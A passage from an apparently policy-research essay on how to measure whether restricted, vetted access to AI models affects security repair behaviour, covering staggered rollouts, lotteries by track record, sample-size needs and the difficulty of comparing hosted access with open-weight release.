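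Companies usually change their rules for everyone at once, which makes the effects hard to measure. Anthropic's October reform changed the tiers and widened the membership at the same time, so comparing September with November can't separate the effects of the two changes from each other, or from whatever else happened in cybersecurity that autumn. Companies could easily stagger changes by applying new conditions at each holder's next renewal. In Lavinda's data, approval under Anthropic's biology programme lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work. Urgent security fixes should still apply to everyone immediately.

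### Testing whether track record matters

Any of these tests can show whether exclusivity works better for holders with good records, as the Chilean game suggested. The provider has to classify applicants' records as good or poor before admission, using evidence such as past repair times, and then estimate the effect separately for each group. In a lottery, it should draw lots within each group so that both have early and late admissions.

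Testing whether exclusive access affects holders with good and poor records differently takes many more holders than testing its effect in one group. Suppose exclusive access cuts late repairs from 20 to 10 percent among holders with good records and leaves them at 40 percent among those with poor records. A study could detect the first effect with about 400 holders with good records, half of them with exclusive access. To show that the effect differs between good and poor records, it would need about 570 holders for each of the four combinations of record and access, or nearly 2,300 altogether. A small study might find a significant effect for good records and none for poor ones, but that alone wouldn't prove that the effects differ.

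The provider would also have to admit some applicants with poor records. It could do this safely only in a low tier, such as one for code review, and the result might not hold for more dangerous tools.

Luck can also distort the classification. An organisation that had no late repairs last year may have been lucky, and is likely to have a few this year even if it is just as careful. Without a comparison group, access would appear to have made the organisation less careful. Using several years of records reduces this problem.

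### Why open release is hard to compare

The comparison between restricted access and open weights matters most to the wider debate, but it is the hardest to make. Researchers can't randomly assign who gets access to published weights, and there is no general record of how people use them. NIH has the same difficulty with GenBank, an open archive of genetic sequences. Its users don't need approval, so NIH can't calculate violations as a share of approved requests.

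Different problems also come to light under each kind of access. A simple count of them could make vetted users look worse because the provider sees even their small lapses, or better because the provider blocks most of the harm.

Researchers could ask organisations that run open models to accept logging and audits, but careless users and criminals would be unlikely to volunteer. A fairer experiment would randomly give some volunteers a private copy of an open model and others restricted access to a hosted copy of it. Auditors would check repairs, account security and the storage of attack code in the same way for both groups. Everyone could still download the open model, so access to the hosted copy wouldn't be exclusive. The experiment would show how hosting and its conditions affect cooperative organisations, but not how exclusivity affects them or what the general public does with open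 weights.
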